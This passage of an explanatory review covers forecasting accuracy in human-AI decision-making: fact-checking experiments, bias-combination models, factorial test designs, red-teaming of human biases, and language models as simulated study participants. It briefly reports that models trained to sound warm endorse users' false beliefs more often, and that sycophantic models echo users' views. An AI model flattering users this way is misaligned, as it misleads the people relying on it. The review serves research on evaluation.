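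The designer could also hide the AI's probabilities and tell people only that 70 percent of all the statements are true. The method predicts that they would then be right with probability V(0.7). Accuracy is 75 percent when the probabilities are shown, so hiding them lowers accuracy if V(0.7) is 72 percent and raises it if V(0.7) is 78 percent. On a graph of V, a straight line from the point at 0.5 to the point at 0.9 passes through 75 percent at 0.7, so showing the probabilities helps if the curve is below the line there. If V is convex, meaning that its curve lies below all such lines, the designer should show people all the AI's information about the cases they decide.

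V need not be convex. If people stop checking as soon as the AI sounds fairly confident, less precise advice can produce better decisions. Agarwal and colleagues cite Dell'Acqua's experiment on recruiters, in which a less precise AI led to higher overall accuracy.

### The fact-checking experiment

The researchers took 41,969 statements from a database built on Wikipedia, 65.4 percent of them true. They used GPT-4o without internet access to estimate the probability that each statement was true, then calibrated its estimates. Participants saw the AI's probability next to the statement, could search the web, and entered their own probability before learning the right answer. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and accurate probabilities raised their chance of winning another $20.

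In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They classified 73.5 percent correctly, almost the same as the 73.3 percent that the AI would have scored alone. When the AI gave a statement a 50 percent chance of being true, people were right 62 percent of the time. When it gave less than 33 percent or more than 69 percent, they did worse than they would have by following it. They also spent about 40 percent less time on statements that the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50 percent. The estimated V was roughly convex, so this loss of effort was too small to justify hiding the AI's probabilities.

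In *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) used V to forecast the accuracy of five policies. In September 2024 they tested the policies on 2,000 new people, who judged eight statements under each policy. They had registered the policies and their cut-offs before this second stage, but not the forecast percentages.

| Policy | Forecast from first stage | Result in second stage |
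|---|---|---|
| People decide all cases and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| The AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| The AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide all cases without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide all cases and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |

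(When people did not see the AI's probability for each statement, the researchers told them what share of the statements they would judge were true.)

Every forecast was within 1.6 percentage points of the result, and the method correctly identified the best policy with automation. This is impressive accuracy for a method based on a single curve measured on other people. However, the first policy repeated the first stage, so it tested only whether the new participants performed like the earlier ones. The two policies with automation were also easier to forecast, because the AI decided more than half of the cases and the researchers already knew its accuracy on them.

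The forecasts were less accurate for the differences between policies, which matter most to a designer. Showing people the AI's probabilities was forecast to raise their accuracy by 6.2 points, but raised it by about 3.5. A joint test of all five forecasts also suggests that chance alone is unlikely to explain the errors (p = 0.010). The researchers also re-estimated V from the second-stage participants who saw every probability, which left four policies to forecast. The joint test no longer rejected the forecasts, but the largest error rose to 2.0 points.

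The policy with three probabilities was a harder test because it showed people numbers that the AI had not produced for those particular statements. The researchers sorted the statements into three groups and showed people the average for each statement's group, which was 24, 57 or 81 percent. V predicted that people would be right 73 percent of the time when they saw 24 percent and 79 percent of the time when they saw 81 percent. They were right 73 and 78 percent of the time. A forecast based on people's unaided accuracy on the same statements, without accounting for how they respond to the AI, would have been 61 and 74 percent.

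Once the AI had taken over the cases it was confident about, showing people its probabilities for the rest added only about 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers also calculated that a statistical formula using both the AI's probabilities and the participants' answers could reach 75.3 percent, hardly better than the 74.9 percent from dividing up the cases. Most of the benefit of using both people and AI therefore came from giving each the right cases, as in the radiology experiment, where combining the two was rarely the best choice.

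### What has to stay the same

All these forecasts assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are shown. In the invented example, this means people would do equally well whether they learn that the AI's probability is 0.7 or that it is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, which also averages 0.7.

Many biases are compatible with this assumption. A person may discount the AI, overrate their own evidence or work less when the AI is confident, provided that these reactions depend only on the displayed probability. Overlapping evidence is a bigger problem. Suppose a person knows exactly what the AI knows. If the AI's probability is 0.5, the person can only guess and will be right half the time. Now suppose the AI is certain about every case, half of them true and half false, but the designer displays only the average of 0.5. The person is also certain and will always be right.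 The same displayed probability can therefore lead to an accuracy of either 50 or 100 percent.

A mild version of this problem probably explains the largest error in the table. The researchers had measured V at about 65 percent on statements that were hard for the AI. People who judged all the statements without the AI's probabilities also saw many that were easy for the AI. These were slightly easier for people too, so people did better than V predicted. The overlap was small, with correlations of only 0.13 to 0.20 between the AI's probabilities and people's unaided ones. It may be much larger when a radiologist and an AI examine the same X-ray, and V would then predict less reliably what happens when a hospital changes what it displays.

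The assumption can also fail if the AI's message is presented differently. In the experiment, the message was always a number. If a hospital replaced "81 percent" with a red warning light, people might respond differently even if the light meant the same thing, so V measured with numbers would not cover the light.

In a free conversation, the model may not display a single probability. The user also sees the model's arguments, and a sycophantic model's answer depends on what the user has said. Two users could both come away with a figure of 70 percent, one after reading a useful source and the other after hearing their own view repeated, but their accuracy would probably differ. Agarwal and colleagues leave explanations and conversation to future research.

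V can also shift even if the display stays the same. People who saw every AI probability were right 73.5 percent of the time in the first stage and 72.3 percent in the second. They also worked faster in the second stage, perhaps because they had more statements to judge. A hospital that measured V in a quiet week might get a different value in a busy one.

If overlap is a concern, a designer can measure the effect of advice directly. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, estimate people's error rate for each kind of case with and without extra information, such as an AI's prediction:

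value of showing the information = error rate without it − error rate with it

Suppose advice lowers errors from 30 to 20 percent for one kind of email and raises them from 15 to 18 percent for another. The designer should show the advice only for the first kind. This method does not assume that only the displayed probability matters, but it requires data on decisions made with and without the advice, and it cannot predict the effect of a display that nobody has tried. If the estimates are poor, the policy can be worse than never showing the information. In two user studies, policies learned this way did at least as well as letting participants choose when to see the information.

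### A forecast for a stronger AI

If V describes people and not the AI, a designer doesn't need another experiment to estimate what a better AI would achieve. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model from 2026, with web search enabled. They kept V from the first stage and had both GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol rate the same 5,000 statements, so the GPT-4o figures differ slightly from the earlier ones.

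| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that people decide under the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With the older model, people who decide every case are slightly more accurate than the AI alone, but with the newer one they would be more than 3 points less accurate. The best policy would still give them about one case in seven, but this would raise accuracy by less than half a point because people would be only slightly better than the AI on most of those cases.

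Nobody has tested this forecast on people, and it may overstate how much they would contribute. GPT-4o had no internet access, so participants could find evidence online that it lacked, but GPT-5.6 Sol can also search the web. If its search doesn't settle a question, a person who finds the same pages will probably struggle to answer it too, and V(0.5) may be lower than the 62 percent measured with GPT-4o. People might also trust a newer model more, which would change V in ways that are harder to predict.

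The researchers checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the database's official answer, and found that answer wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them. The model's real accuracy may therefore be well above 86.4 percent.

### The same mistake from different causes

The participants gave the AI's probabilities too little weight. V does not show why, because distrust of the AI and overconfidence in one's own evidence could produce the same curve. To separate these two causes, Agarwal and colleagues used the probabilities participants entered and compared people who saw the AI's probabilities with people who did not.

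They found that overconfidence was the main cause. Participants in the first stage were wrong about 29 percent of the statements they rated as certainly false and 16 percent of those they rated as certainly true. Using the evidence perfectly would have raised accuracy by 2.2 points. Correcting overconfidence alone would have raised it by 1.7 points, and correcting the discount on the AI's probabilities alone would have raised it by 0.1.

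A team that included some of the same researchers had found the opposite in radiologists, who mainly discounted the AI. When the same log-odds formula is fitted to both groups, the fact-checkers give the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own 1.6, while the radiologists give the AI's evidence 0.26 and their own roughly 0.9. Both groups put less weight on the AI's evidence than on their own, but they would need different training.

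Suppose the prior probability that a condition is present is 50 percent. A person's own evidence favours "present" by 1.0 in log-odds, and independent evidence from the AI favours "absent" by 1.5. The correct log-odds are therefore −0.5, which is a 38 percent chance that the condition is present. The table shows the probability each group would give before and after training that corrects one of the two weights to 1.

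| | No training | Trained to weigh the AI correctly | Trained to weigh own evidence correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the fact-checkers | 60% | 52% | 45% |
| Weights of the radiologists | 62% | 35% | 65% |

Without training, both groups would wrongly answer "present", with almost the same confidence. Teaching people to trust the AI would correct the radiologists' answer but not the fact-checkers'. Teaching them to be less confident in their own evidence would correct the fact-checkers' answer and make the radiologists slightly worse.

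Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in task and method. The researchers had not preregistered the analysis of the fact-checkers' biases, which assumes that everyone combines evidence by the same rule. The radiologists' weights also depended heavily on the method.

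Designers can use V alone to divide up cases, but they need the diagnosis to train people. They must also measure V again after the training, because successful training would change it.

Exaggerating the AI's confidence is a possible alternative to training, but it could slightly reduce accuracy. The researchers calculated the best exaggeration for a designer who assumes people will take the displayed numbers at face value. The AI would report 100 percent whenever its real probability was at least 75 percent, and 0 percent whenever it was 32 percent or less. The designer would expect accuracy to rise from 73.5 to 74.7 percent. But if people learned what the exaggerated numbers meant, V implies that accuracy would be 73.3 percent, compared with 73.5 percent with honest numbers.

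### Models that predict many anomalies at once

Psychologists who study gambles have tried to predict combined behaviour with a single model that contains several tendencies. They fit the whole model to a wide range of choices, so they do not have to measure each tendency in a separate experiment.

*From Anomalies to Forecasts* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2017) begins with 14 anomalies, or ways people depart from choosing the option with the highest average payoff. Some work against each other. For example, people often overweight rare events when they read a description of a gamble, but underweight them when they learn from experience. One choice was between 2 shekels for certain and a gamble that paid 101 shekels with a probability of 1 percent and 1 shekel otherwise, which is also worth 2 shekels on average. Participants chose the gamble 55 percent of the time from the description alone,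 and 43 percent of the time once they saw the outcomes after each choice.

Prospect theory, the best-known model of such choices, originally covered four of the anomalies. Researchers had explained others with different models, and it was unclear which model to use when several anomalies could apply at once. The economist Alvin Roth joked that papers proposing such models should include a toll-free number people could call to ask when each model applied.

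Erev and colleagues proposed a model called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools). As *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) summarises it, a person values each option by adding an estimate of its average payoff, the mean of up to three imagined outcomes, and some random noise. The imagined outcomes come from four mental tools:

- drawing outcomes with their real probabilities
- treating all outcomes as equally likely
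- considering only whether a payoff is a gain or a loss
- expecting the worst outcome.

A person who imagines three outcomes of the 101-shekel gamble using the real probabilities will miss the big prize 97 percent of the time. The gamble then seems to pay 1 shekel, so the certain 2 shekels look better. A person who treats the two outcomes as equally likely will imagine an average of 51 shekels and prefer the gamble. The model can therefore produce either underweighting or overweighting of rare events, depending on which tool people use. Erev and colleagues conclude that feedback makes people pay more attention to which option usually turns out better, which would explain why the gamble lost its appeal. People also imagine only a few outcomes, so using one tool more often means using another less, and adding up the tools' separate effects would give the wrong answer.

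#### Competitions to predict new choices

A model with this many parts can easily fit existing data without predicting new data. To guard against this, the researchers described each choice by 11 features, such as the size of the payoffs, whether the probabilities were known, and whether people received feedback. They tested 30 choices that covered the 14 anomalies and 60 more selected at random, and used all 90 to develop BEAST. In 2015 they published the results and invited other researchers to predict a new set of choices, which they tested and kept secret until every team had submitted a model.

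Researchers submitted 25 models, and the 12 best were all variants of BEAST. *DC44*, Cohen and Cohen's description of the winning entry, reports a mean squared error of 0.00584 initially and 0.0088 on the competition's choices. So the model's typical error in predicting the share of people who chose an option rose from about 8 to 9 percentage points.

A second competition, in 2018, added machine learning. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) gave teams data on 210 choices and tested the teams' models on 60 new ones. A model's score was the number of people a researcher would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did, so a higher score is better.

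| Model in the 2018 competition | Rank | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning with BEAST's predictions and its separate tendencies as inputs | 1 | 23.7 |
| Best model without machine learning, based mainly on BEAST | 2 | 22.7 |
| Only model that used no behavioural theory | 16 | 15.2 |

The gap between the top two models could be due to chance. The winner's predictions also had a correlation of 0.96 with those of BEAST, so the machine learning mostly made small corrections.

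Plonsky and colleagues then tested whether the winner needed both kinds of input. Its predictions got worse when they removed BEAST's forecast and left only the separate tendencies, such as a preference for options that usually pay more, and also when they kept the forecast and removed the tendencies. So with only 210 choices to learn from, the algorithm could not work out how the biases combine from a list of them, and it did better when a psychological model had already combined them. The quality of that model also mattered. On 48 new choices without feedback, BEAST alone scored 15.2 and the best version of prospect theory scored 7.2.

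These results show that researchers can predict the joint effect of many biases in new choices. But those choices came from the same range of gambles as the old ones, and the models in the table predict the share of people who choose an option, not what a particular person will do. (The 2018 competition had a separate contest for predicting individuals' choices.) BEAST also needs payoffs and probabilities, which a mammogram does not provide. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) combines BEAST with language models to predict choices between lotteries described in words. One of its methods first trains a model on 20,000 artificial choices labelled by BEAST. A similar model for AI-assisted decisions would need data on many combinations of features such as the AI's accuracy, the order of advice and evidence, and how common the outcome is.

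#### Centaur and its critics

With enough data, researchers may not need to specify any tendencies. In 2025, Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model they had trained further on Psych-101, a large collection of human choices from psychology experiments. They aimed to predict and simulate human behaviour in any domain. They reported that Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than existing psychological models did, and that it remained accurate after some changes to the tasks.

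Much of the criticism concerns the claim that Centaur is a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people choose. The same approach could in principle fit data from any source, including non-human sources. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can produce the same answers in different ways, so a comparison with people should cover the process as well as the output.

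A hospital that only wants to know how many mistakes its radiologists will make could accept a forecast without a mechanism, just as it could use V without a diagnosis. The criticism matters more when conditions change. BEAST's tools give a reason to expect people to choose differently when they start to receive feedback, and Agarwal and colleagues could trace a forecasting error to a specific assumption. With Centaur, it is harder to tell in advance which changes will make the predictions fail. Its accurate predictions for new people in familiar experiments are weak evidence that it could predict how radiologists would respond to a new AI system. A hospital would have to check Centaur's forecasts against decisions made with that system.

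## How should evaluations and red-team exercises test biases in combination?

A hospital can check a forecast only against decisions that people make with the actual software, whether the forecast comes from separately measured biases, a single curve or a trained model. The check needs planning because ten biases can combine in more than a thousand ways.

### From a decision to a scored forecast

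Suppose a hospital wants to know how three biases affect recall decisions after mammograms: anchoring (A), base-rate neglect (B) and confirmation bias (C). It begins by choosing the decision and setting the cost of each kind of error. If a missed cancer is as bad as 20 needless recalls, a condition with 9 needless recalls and 1 missed cancer costs 29, while a condition with 4 of each costs 84. The second has fewer errors but is much worse. (The examples below count all errors equally to keep the arithmetic short.)

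Next, researchers measure each bias alone by changing one feature of the task:

- For anchoring, the software's suggestion appears either before or after the radiologist studies the image.
- For base-rate neglect, the screen either omits or shows how common cancer is among the women screened.
- For confirmation bias, the referral note either does or does not suggest a diagnosis.

Showing or omitting the base rate does not fully determine whether people neglect it, so the forecast applies to these changes in the task, not to the biases in general.

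Every group needs to see the same mix of right and wrong suggestions, because a test with only wrong ones cannot distinguish better judgement from general wariness. The software must also stay the same. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda that grew out of a 2025 workshop, warns that a company can update or withdraw a model between tests, and recommends recording the model version and the full prompts. Since a language model can answer the same question differently each time, showing all participants the same saved answers may be simplest.

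The researchers register the combination rule and the error rates it predicts before they look at the combined results. If theory doesn't favour one rule, they can use some combinations to choose a rule and hold back the rest for the final score.

In the invented results below, the error rate is 10 percent with no bias, 20 percent with A, 30 percent with B and 15 percent with C.

| Biases at work | Use | Strongest bias decides | Addition | Log-odds | Observed |
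|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Choosing the rule | 30% | 40% | 49.1% | 48% |
| A and C | Held back | 20% | 25% | 28.4% | 27% |
| B and C | Held back | 30% | 35% | 40.5% | 36% |
| A, B and C | Held back | 30% | 45% | 60.5% | 50% |

Log-odds is almost exactly right for A and B, so researchers who tested only that pair would adopt it. But on the three held-back combinations, it misses by an average of 5.5 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for addition and 11 for the strongest-bias rule. If each observed rate came from 700 decisions, sampling error would make even a perfect forecast miss by about 1.4 points, so addition's 2.7 is fairly good.

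A stricter test would also hold out some radiologists and images. Otherwise a rule could pass because it fits the people and cases the researchers used to choose it.

### How many decisions a test needs

In a balanced two-by-two design, a quarter of the decisions fall in each condition. The average effect of bias A compares one half of the decisions with the other half. The interaction contrast compares A's effects with and without B, each of which rests on only half the data. If N is the total number of decisions and s is the spread of a single outcome, then

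standard error of an average effect = 2s / √N

standard error of the interaction contrast = 4s / √N

The interaction contrast has twice the standard error of the average effect. Halving a standard error takes four times the data, so detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times the sample, and detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times.

Suppose bias A adds 15 percentage points to the error rate when B is present and 5 when it is absent. The average effect is 10 points, and so is the interaction contrast, which is the difference between the two effects. If A instead adds 12.5 and 7.5 points, the average effect is still 10 but the contrast is only 5. The table shows the sample size needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting each effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, when error rates are near 50 percent.

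| What the researchers want to detect | Independent decisions needed |
|---|---|
| Average effect of 10 points | About 780 |
| Interaction contrast of 10 points | About 3,100 |
| Interaction contrast of 5 points | About 12,600 |

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a critique of simulated experiments, cites a 2018 blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman that has the sixteenfold figure in its title.

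The sample also depends on which combination rules the researchers want to tell apart. In the hospital example, addition predicts a joint error rate of 40 percent for A and B. If another rule is correct, these are the total numbers of decisions needed for an 80 percent chance of rejecting addition:

| Correct rule | Joint error rate | Independent decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the risk ratios | 60% | About 550 |
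| Add on the log-odds scale | 49% | About 2,700 |
| Let the strongest bias decide | 30% | About 2,100 |
| Treat the biases as independent causes | 38% | About 44,000 |

Few hospitals could afford the last test, and few would need it, since a difference of 2 points would rarely change what they do.

#### A real interaction with too few people

In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) tested whether mental load strengthens two biases. They had 1,648 people make one of six choices in a conversation with a chatbot. Beforehand, some answered simple questions about their preferences, while others had to compare options described in terms of each other and remember the details.

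One problem tested the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Pilli and Nallur measured it with Cohen's *h*, which expresses the difference between two percentages; the difference between 50 and 60 percent, for example, is about 0.2. The effect was 0.21 after the simple conversation and 0.73 after the complex one. They report a z-score of 3.53 for the increase, above the 1.96 threshold for statistical significance.

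The evidence is weaker than it looks from that figure. Only 177 people faced this problem, about 44 in each of the four conditions. The researchers had planned for groups of about 42 to detect a medium-sized effect of a single factor. With groups of 44, each framing effect has a standard error of about 0.21, roughly twice the value implied by the published confidence intervals. With that larger standard error, the increase has a z-score of about 1.7, so chance could explain it.

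#### Repeated decisions by the same person

The sample sizes above assume independent decisions, but a radiologist who makes one error is often more likely than colleagues to make another. If each radiologist reads m cases under one condition and the correlation between outcomes from the same radiologist is r, the researchers must multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With 40 cases each and a correlation of only 0.05, the multiplier is 2.95. Instead of 3,100 independent decisions, the study would need more than 9,000 readings by about 230 radiologists.

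The researchers can reduce this number by having every radiologist work under every condition, so that differences between people cancel out. But experience in one condition may then affect the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use the same simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy differed between tasks, but participants' opinions of it partly carried over. When someone's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was, on average, 3 to 4 points higher.

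A radiologist who has just seen many wrong suggestions could distrust the software in the next condition. Randomising the order of conditions stops this effect from always favouring the same one, but doesn't remove it. If the effect is likely to be large, giving each radiologist only one condition and recruiting more radiologists is safer.

### Testing ten biases without 1,024 conditions

Ten biases, each either present or absent, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible conditions and 45 pairs. Testing every pair in its own two-by-two experiment would take about 140,000 decisions, at 3,100 per pair.

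A factorial design varies all ten biases at once, so every decision provides information about every bias. The same 3,100 decisions can measure all 45 pairwise interactions, each as precisely as a separate experiment would. With 45 tests at the 5 percent level, however, about two interactions would appear significant by chance even if none were real. Correcting for this raises the sample to about 6,700 decisions, still less than a twentieth of the total for 45 separate experiments.

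The hospital doesn't have to run all 1,024 conditions either. A fractional factorial design uses a carefully chosen subset, but researchers then can't tell some effects apart. Suppose they test biases A, B and C with only four of the eight possible conditions, and don't know that C has no effect.

| Condition | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Only C | 10% |
| Only A | 20% |
| Only B | 30% |
| A, B and C | 60% |

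The average error rate is 35 percent when C is present and 25 percent when it is absent, but this 10-point difference comes entirely from the interaction between A and B. It looks like an effect of C because, in this design, C is present whenever A and B are both present or both absent, so its effect and their interaction produce the same pattern. Statisticians call this aliasing, and a larger sample can't fix it.

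Testing a larger fraction of the possible combinations of biases separates more of their effects. For ten biases, a standard design with 32 conditions separates the effect of each bias from the interactions between pairs, but cannot separate some of those interactions from each other. A design with 128 conditions can separate all 45 pairwise interactions if interactions among three or more biases are negligible. With 6,700 decisions, each of the 128 conditions would have about 52 decisions.

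Each bias is present in half of these conditions, so each estimated interaction is an average over many combinations of the other eight biases. If most radiologists in the clinic have only two or three biases at once, that average may not describe them well.

#### Pairwise coverage

Software testers face a similar problem when a program has many settings. They often use pairwise coverage, which requires that, for every pair of settings, each combination of values occurs in at least one test. Ten biases, each either present or absent, give 180 such combinations, four for each pair, and six tests can cover them all.

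Six tests can cover ten biases. One test has no biases, and each bias appears in a different set of three tests from the other five. There are exactly ten such sets, one for each bias. Any two sets share at least one test, so every pair of biases occurs together somewhere. Because no two sets are the same, each bias in a pair also occurs somewhere without the other.

This method works well for software that fails the same way every time, but people's decisions vary. If a pair of biases raises the error rate from 10 to 20 percent, one decision per test will reveal almost nothing. With more decisions, researchers could measure each test's error rate, but they could not tell which pair was responsible because each of the five tests combines six biases. An opposing bias could also hide a harmful pair by cancelling its effect. Of the 120 possible sets of three biases, 30 never occur together in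 any test.

Pairwise coverage is better for checking the interface than for predicting errors. For instance, it could reveal that a warning disappears when a hospital combines two display settings.

### Searching for failures and measuring how often they happen

Red-teamers look for a combination of biases that makes the human-AI system fail, while an evaluation estimates how often the system fails in normal use. Confusing the two can lead a hospital to overestimate or underestimate its risk.

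Suppose a red team finds that radiologists are wrong in half of all cases when the software misses a tumour, the referral note is reassuring and the radiologist is in a hurry. If this happens in 2 percent of cases and the error rate is otherwise 10 percent, then

overall error rate = 0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × 10 = 10.8 percent

The combination adds less than 1 point to the overall rate, but it would still matter to the hospital if the errors are missed cancers. An evaluation could easily overlook the combination, because a random sample of 100 cases would include about two of this kind, and about one sample in eight would include none.

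A red team's failure to find problems is also weak evidence of safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence by more than 100 experts, points out that red teams often miss faults, especially when they have limited access or resources. Results depend too on who is on the team, what instructions they receive and how many rounds they attempt. A red team should therefore report every combination of biases it tested, including those that caused no problems.

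#### Why the worst result looks better on a retest

Suppose a red team tests 128 combinations of biases with 50 decisions each, and the true error rate is 20 percent for all of them. The team should expect 10 errors per combination, but by chance the worst will typically have about 18, an error rate of 36 percent. If the team tests that combination again with new decisions, it should expect an error rate of 20 percent.

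The same thing happens when some combinations really are worse. Suppose the true error rates vary around 20 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points, and measuring each rate on 50 decisions adds random error with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. The worst observed rate will then be about 40 percent, but the true rate for that combination will average only about 29 percent. The team has found a real weakness but overestimated it, because the combination with the worst observed rate tends to have both a high true rate and extra errors due to chance.

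The more combinations a team searches, the more it exaggerates the error rate of the worst one it finds. Adding decisions only to the combinations that look bad, and stopping when one looks bad enough, also increases the exaggeration. The team therefore needs to estimate the error rate again with new people and cases, leaving out the original decisions. About 320 independent decisions would measure an error rate near 29 percent to within 5 points either way.

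The same caution applies to remedies. If a hospital changes its software after the worst result, the error rate will probably fall on a retest even if the change did nothing. To measure the change's effect, the hospital should randomly assign the old and new versions to different radiologists during the retest.

### Can language models stand in for users?

Large samples are expensive, so some researchers use language models to simulate human participants. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with three models, using as many simulated participants as the originals had human ones. The table shows how often effects that were statistically significant in people were also significant, and in the same direction, in each model. A main effect is the effect of a single factor.

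| Model | Main effects reproduced | Interactions reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.7% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.6% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.2% | 62.9% |

Interactions are also harder to replicate with people, so the gap may not come only from the models. A more serious concern is that the models' effects were two to three times as large as people's. The models also showed a significant main effect in 68 to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025) describes another test, in which Yeykelis and colleagues used Claude 3.5 to repeat 133 findings from media research. The model reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 27 percent of the interactions.

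Newer models are not necessarily better at this. Pilli and Nallur gave seven models the same choices and conversations as their human participants. The table shows the size of each bias after the simple and complex conversations, again as Cohen's *h*, which has a maximum of about 3.1. They briefly instructed GPT-4.1 to act as a study participant and, in one condition, also told it to be highly susceptible to bias.

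| Problem | People | GPT-4.1, brief instruction | GPT-4.1, told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two risky plans | 0.21 → 0.73 | 1.77 → 2.45 | 0.69 → 0.81 |
| Public transport or car | 0.23 → 0.57 | 2.22 → 1.98 | 0.35 → 0.74 |
| Investment | 0.08 → 0.04 | 0.15 → 0.01 | 2.77 → 2.76 |

Telling the model to be biased made it respond more like people on the transport problem, but gave it a very large bias on the investment problem, where people had almost none. A researcher without the human results would not know which instruction to use.

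Pilli and Nallur conclude that GPT-4 models reproduced the way mental load changes people's biases, but the evidence is thin. With the instruction to be biased, changes in GPT-4.1 had a correlation of 0.77 with changes in people. This result covers only six problems and could be due to chance (p = 0.07). With the brief instruction, the newer GPT-5 had a correlation of −0.77, so it tended to change in the opposite direction from people.

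#### Simulating reliance on an AI's answer

In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tested simulated users on a decision closer to those in this field. In an earlier experiment, 50 people read the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on the full answer or look up the answer themselves. The questions covered five subjects, and the AI sounded confident, moderately confident or unsure.

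The best of the larger models, Mistral Small, was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points when predicting people's reliance rates, and by 8.3 points when estimating the differences between subjects. Assuming no difference between subjects would have been more accurate, with an average error of 4.6 points. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with 50 new people would give an error of about 3.5 points.

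They also varied the AI's stated specialty separately from the subject of the question. When the AI sounded confident, presenting it as a specialist in mathematics rather than law lowered Mistral Small's average reliance by only 0.4 points, but a specialty that matched the question raised reliance by 13.3 points. The average difference was small because specialty and subject interacted. A mathematics specialist seemed more reliable on mathematics and less reliable elsewhere, so the two effects nearly cancelled. People may respond in the same way, but nobody has run this version of the experiment with them.

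The models were fairly small or old, and the researchers had only the human participants' average results. Stronger models might do better, but a hospital would need human data to find out.

#### Simulated conversations

Researchers can also test many conversations quickly by having simulated users talk with the AI. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. As a result, AI systems succeeded more often with them than with people.

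Simulated users can also make AI systems look either worse or better than they are with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that on tasks where AI systems never succeeded with simulated users, they succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people in the United States. On tasks with a 60 percent success rate in simulation, they succeeded with people 39 percent of the time. These errors partly cancel in an average over all tasks, so a close match in overall success would be poor evidence that the simulation is accurate.

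In tests of combined biases, the variation between simulated users matters as much as their average. *AI Behavioral Science* notes that simulated groups often vary less than human ones, and recommends checking the spread and the extreme results against human data not used to tune the simulation. If simulated radiologists all have nearly the same moderate bias, they may all fail to cross a cut-off that the most biased real radiologists would cross.

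*Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in economics, adds that a model's training data may include published experiments. The important test is therefore whether the model can predict the results of entirely new designs. The paper recommends collecting at least some human responses and using simulated ones to supplement them.

Simulated users are more useful for red-teaming than for evaluation, because a red team can retest any suspicious combination with people. But simulated users still can't show which combinations are safe. Suppose 5 of the 45 pairs of biases interact, and a simulation detects half of those and wrongly flags 30 percent of the other 40. It will flag about 15 pairs for human testing but miss two or three of the five that interact.

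### What current guidance covers

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how AI models perform in tests before release and how they behave in use. One of their examples is a study of models trained to sound warm. These models made certain errors, such as endorsing users' false beliefs, 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet scored about as well as other models on standard tests. Bengio and colleagues argue that to assess such risks, researchers need to examine how different users interact with a system and what happens as a result.

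Two of the methods they list cover the whole human-AI system. Field-testing measures performance and consequences in a real workplace. System safety analysis, which comes from engineering, traces how hazards can arise from interactions between software, people and working conditions, even if no single component fails. This analysis could help a hospital decide which combinations of biases to test, but the hospital would still need an experiment to estimate error rates.

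The report's section on automation bias also mentions anchoring and confirmation bias, but gives no method for predicting their combined effect. It makes no policy recommendations, and its lists describe existing practices and proposals rather than a required procedure. *AI Behavioral Science* warns that combining components may amplify their biases. It calls for researchers to study AI within the interactions it creates, and to consider the AI's role, the design of the interaction and who has the right to decide.

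Bengio and colleagues mention a proposal called the "reliance drill", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff rely too much on AI. A hospital could expand this into a small factorial test using old mammograms with known outcomes, which would put no patients at risk. It could mix right and wrong AI suggestions, show them before or after the radiologist's own judgement, and run some sessions under time pressure. The results would show whether haste and early advice do more harm together than separately.

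The hospital would have to repeat the drill, because its staff's performance may change as they use the software. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 percent lower three months after their workplace introduced it. A forecast based on their old unaided error rate would then be too optimistic, even if its combination rule were still correct.
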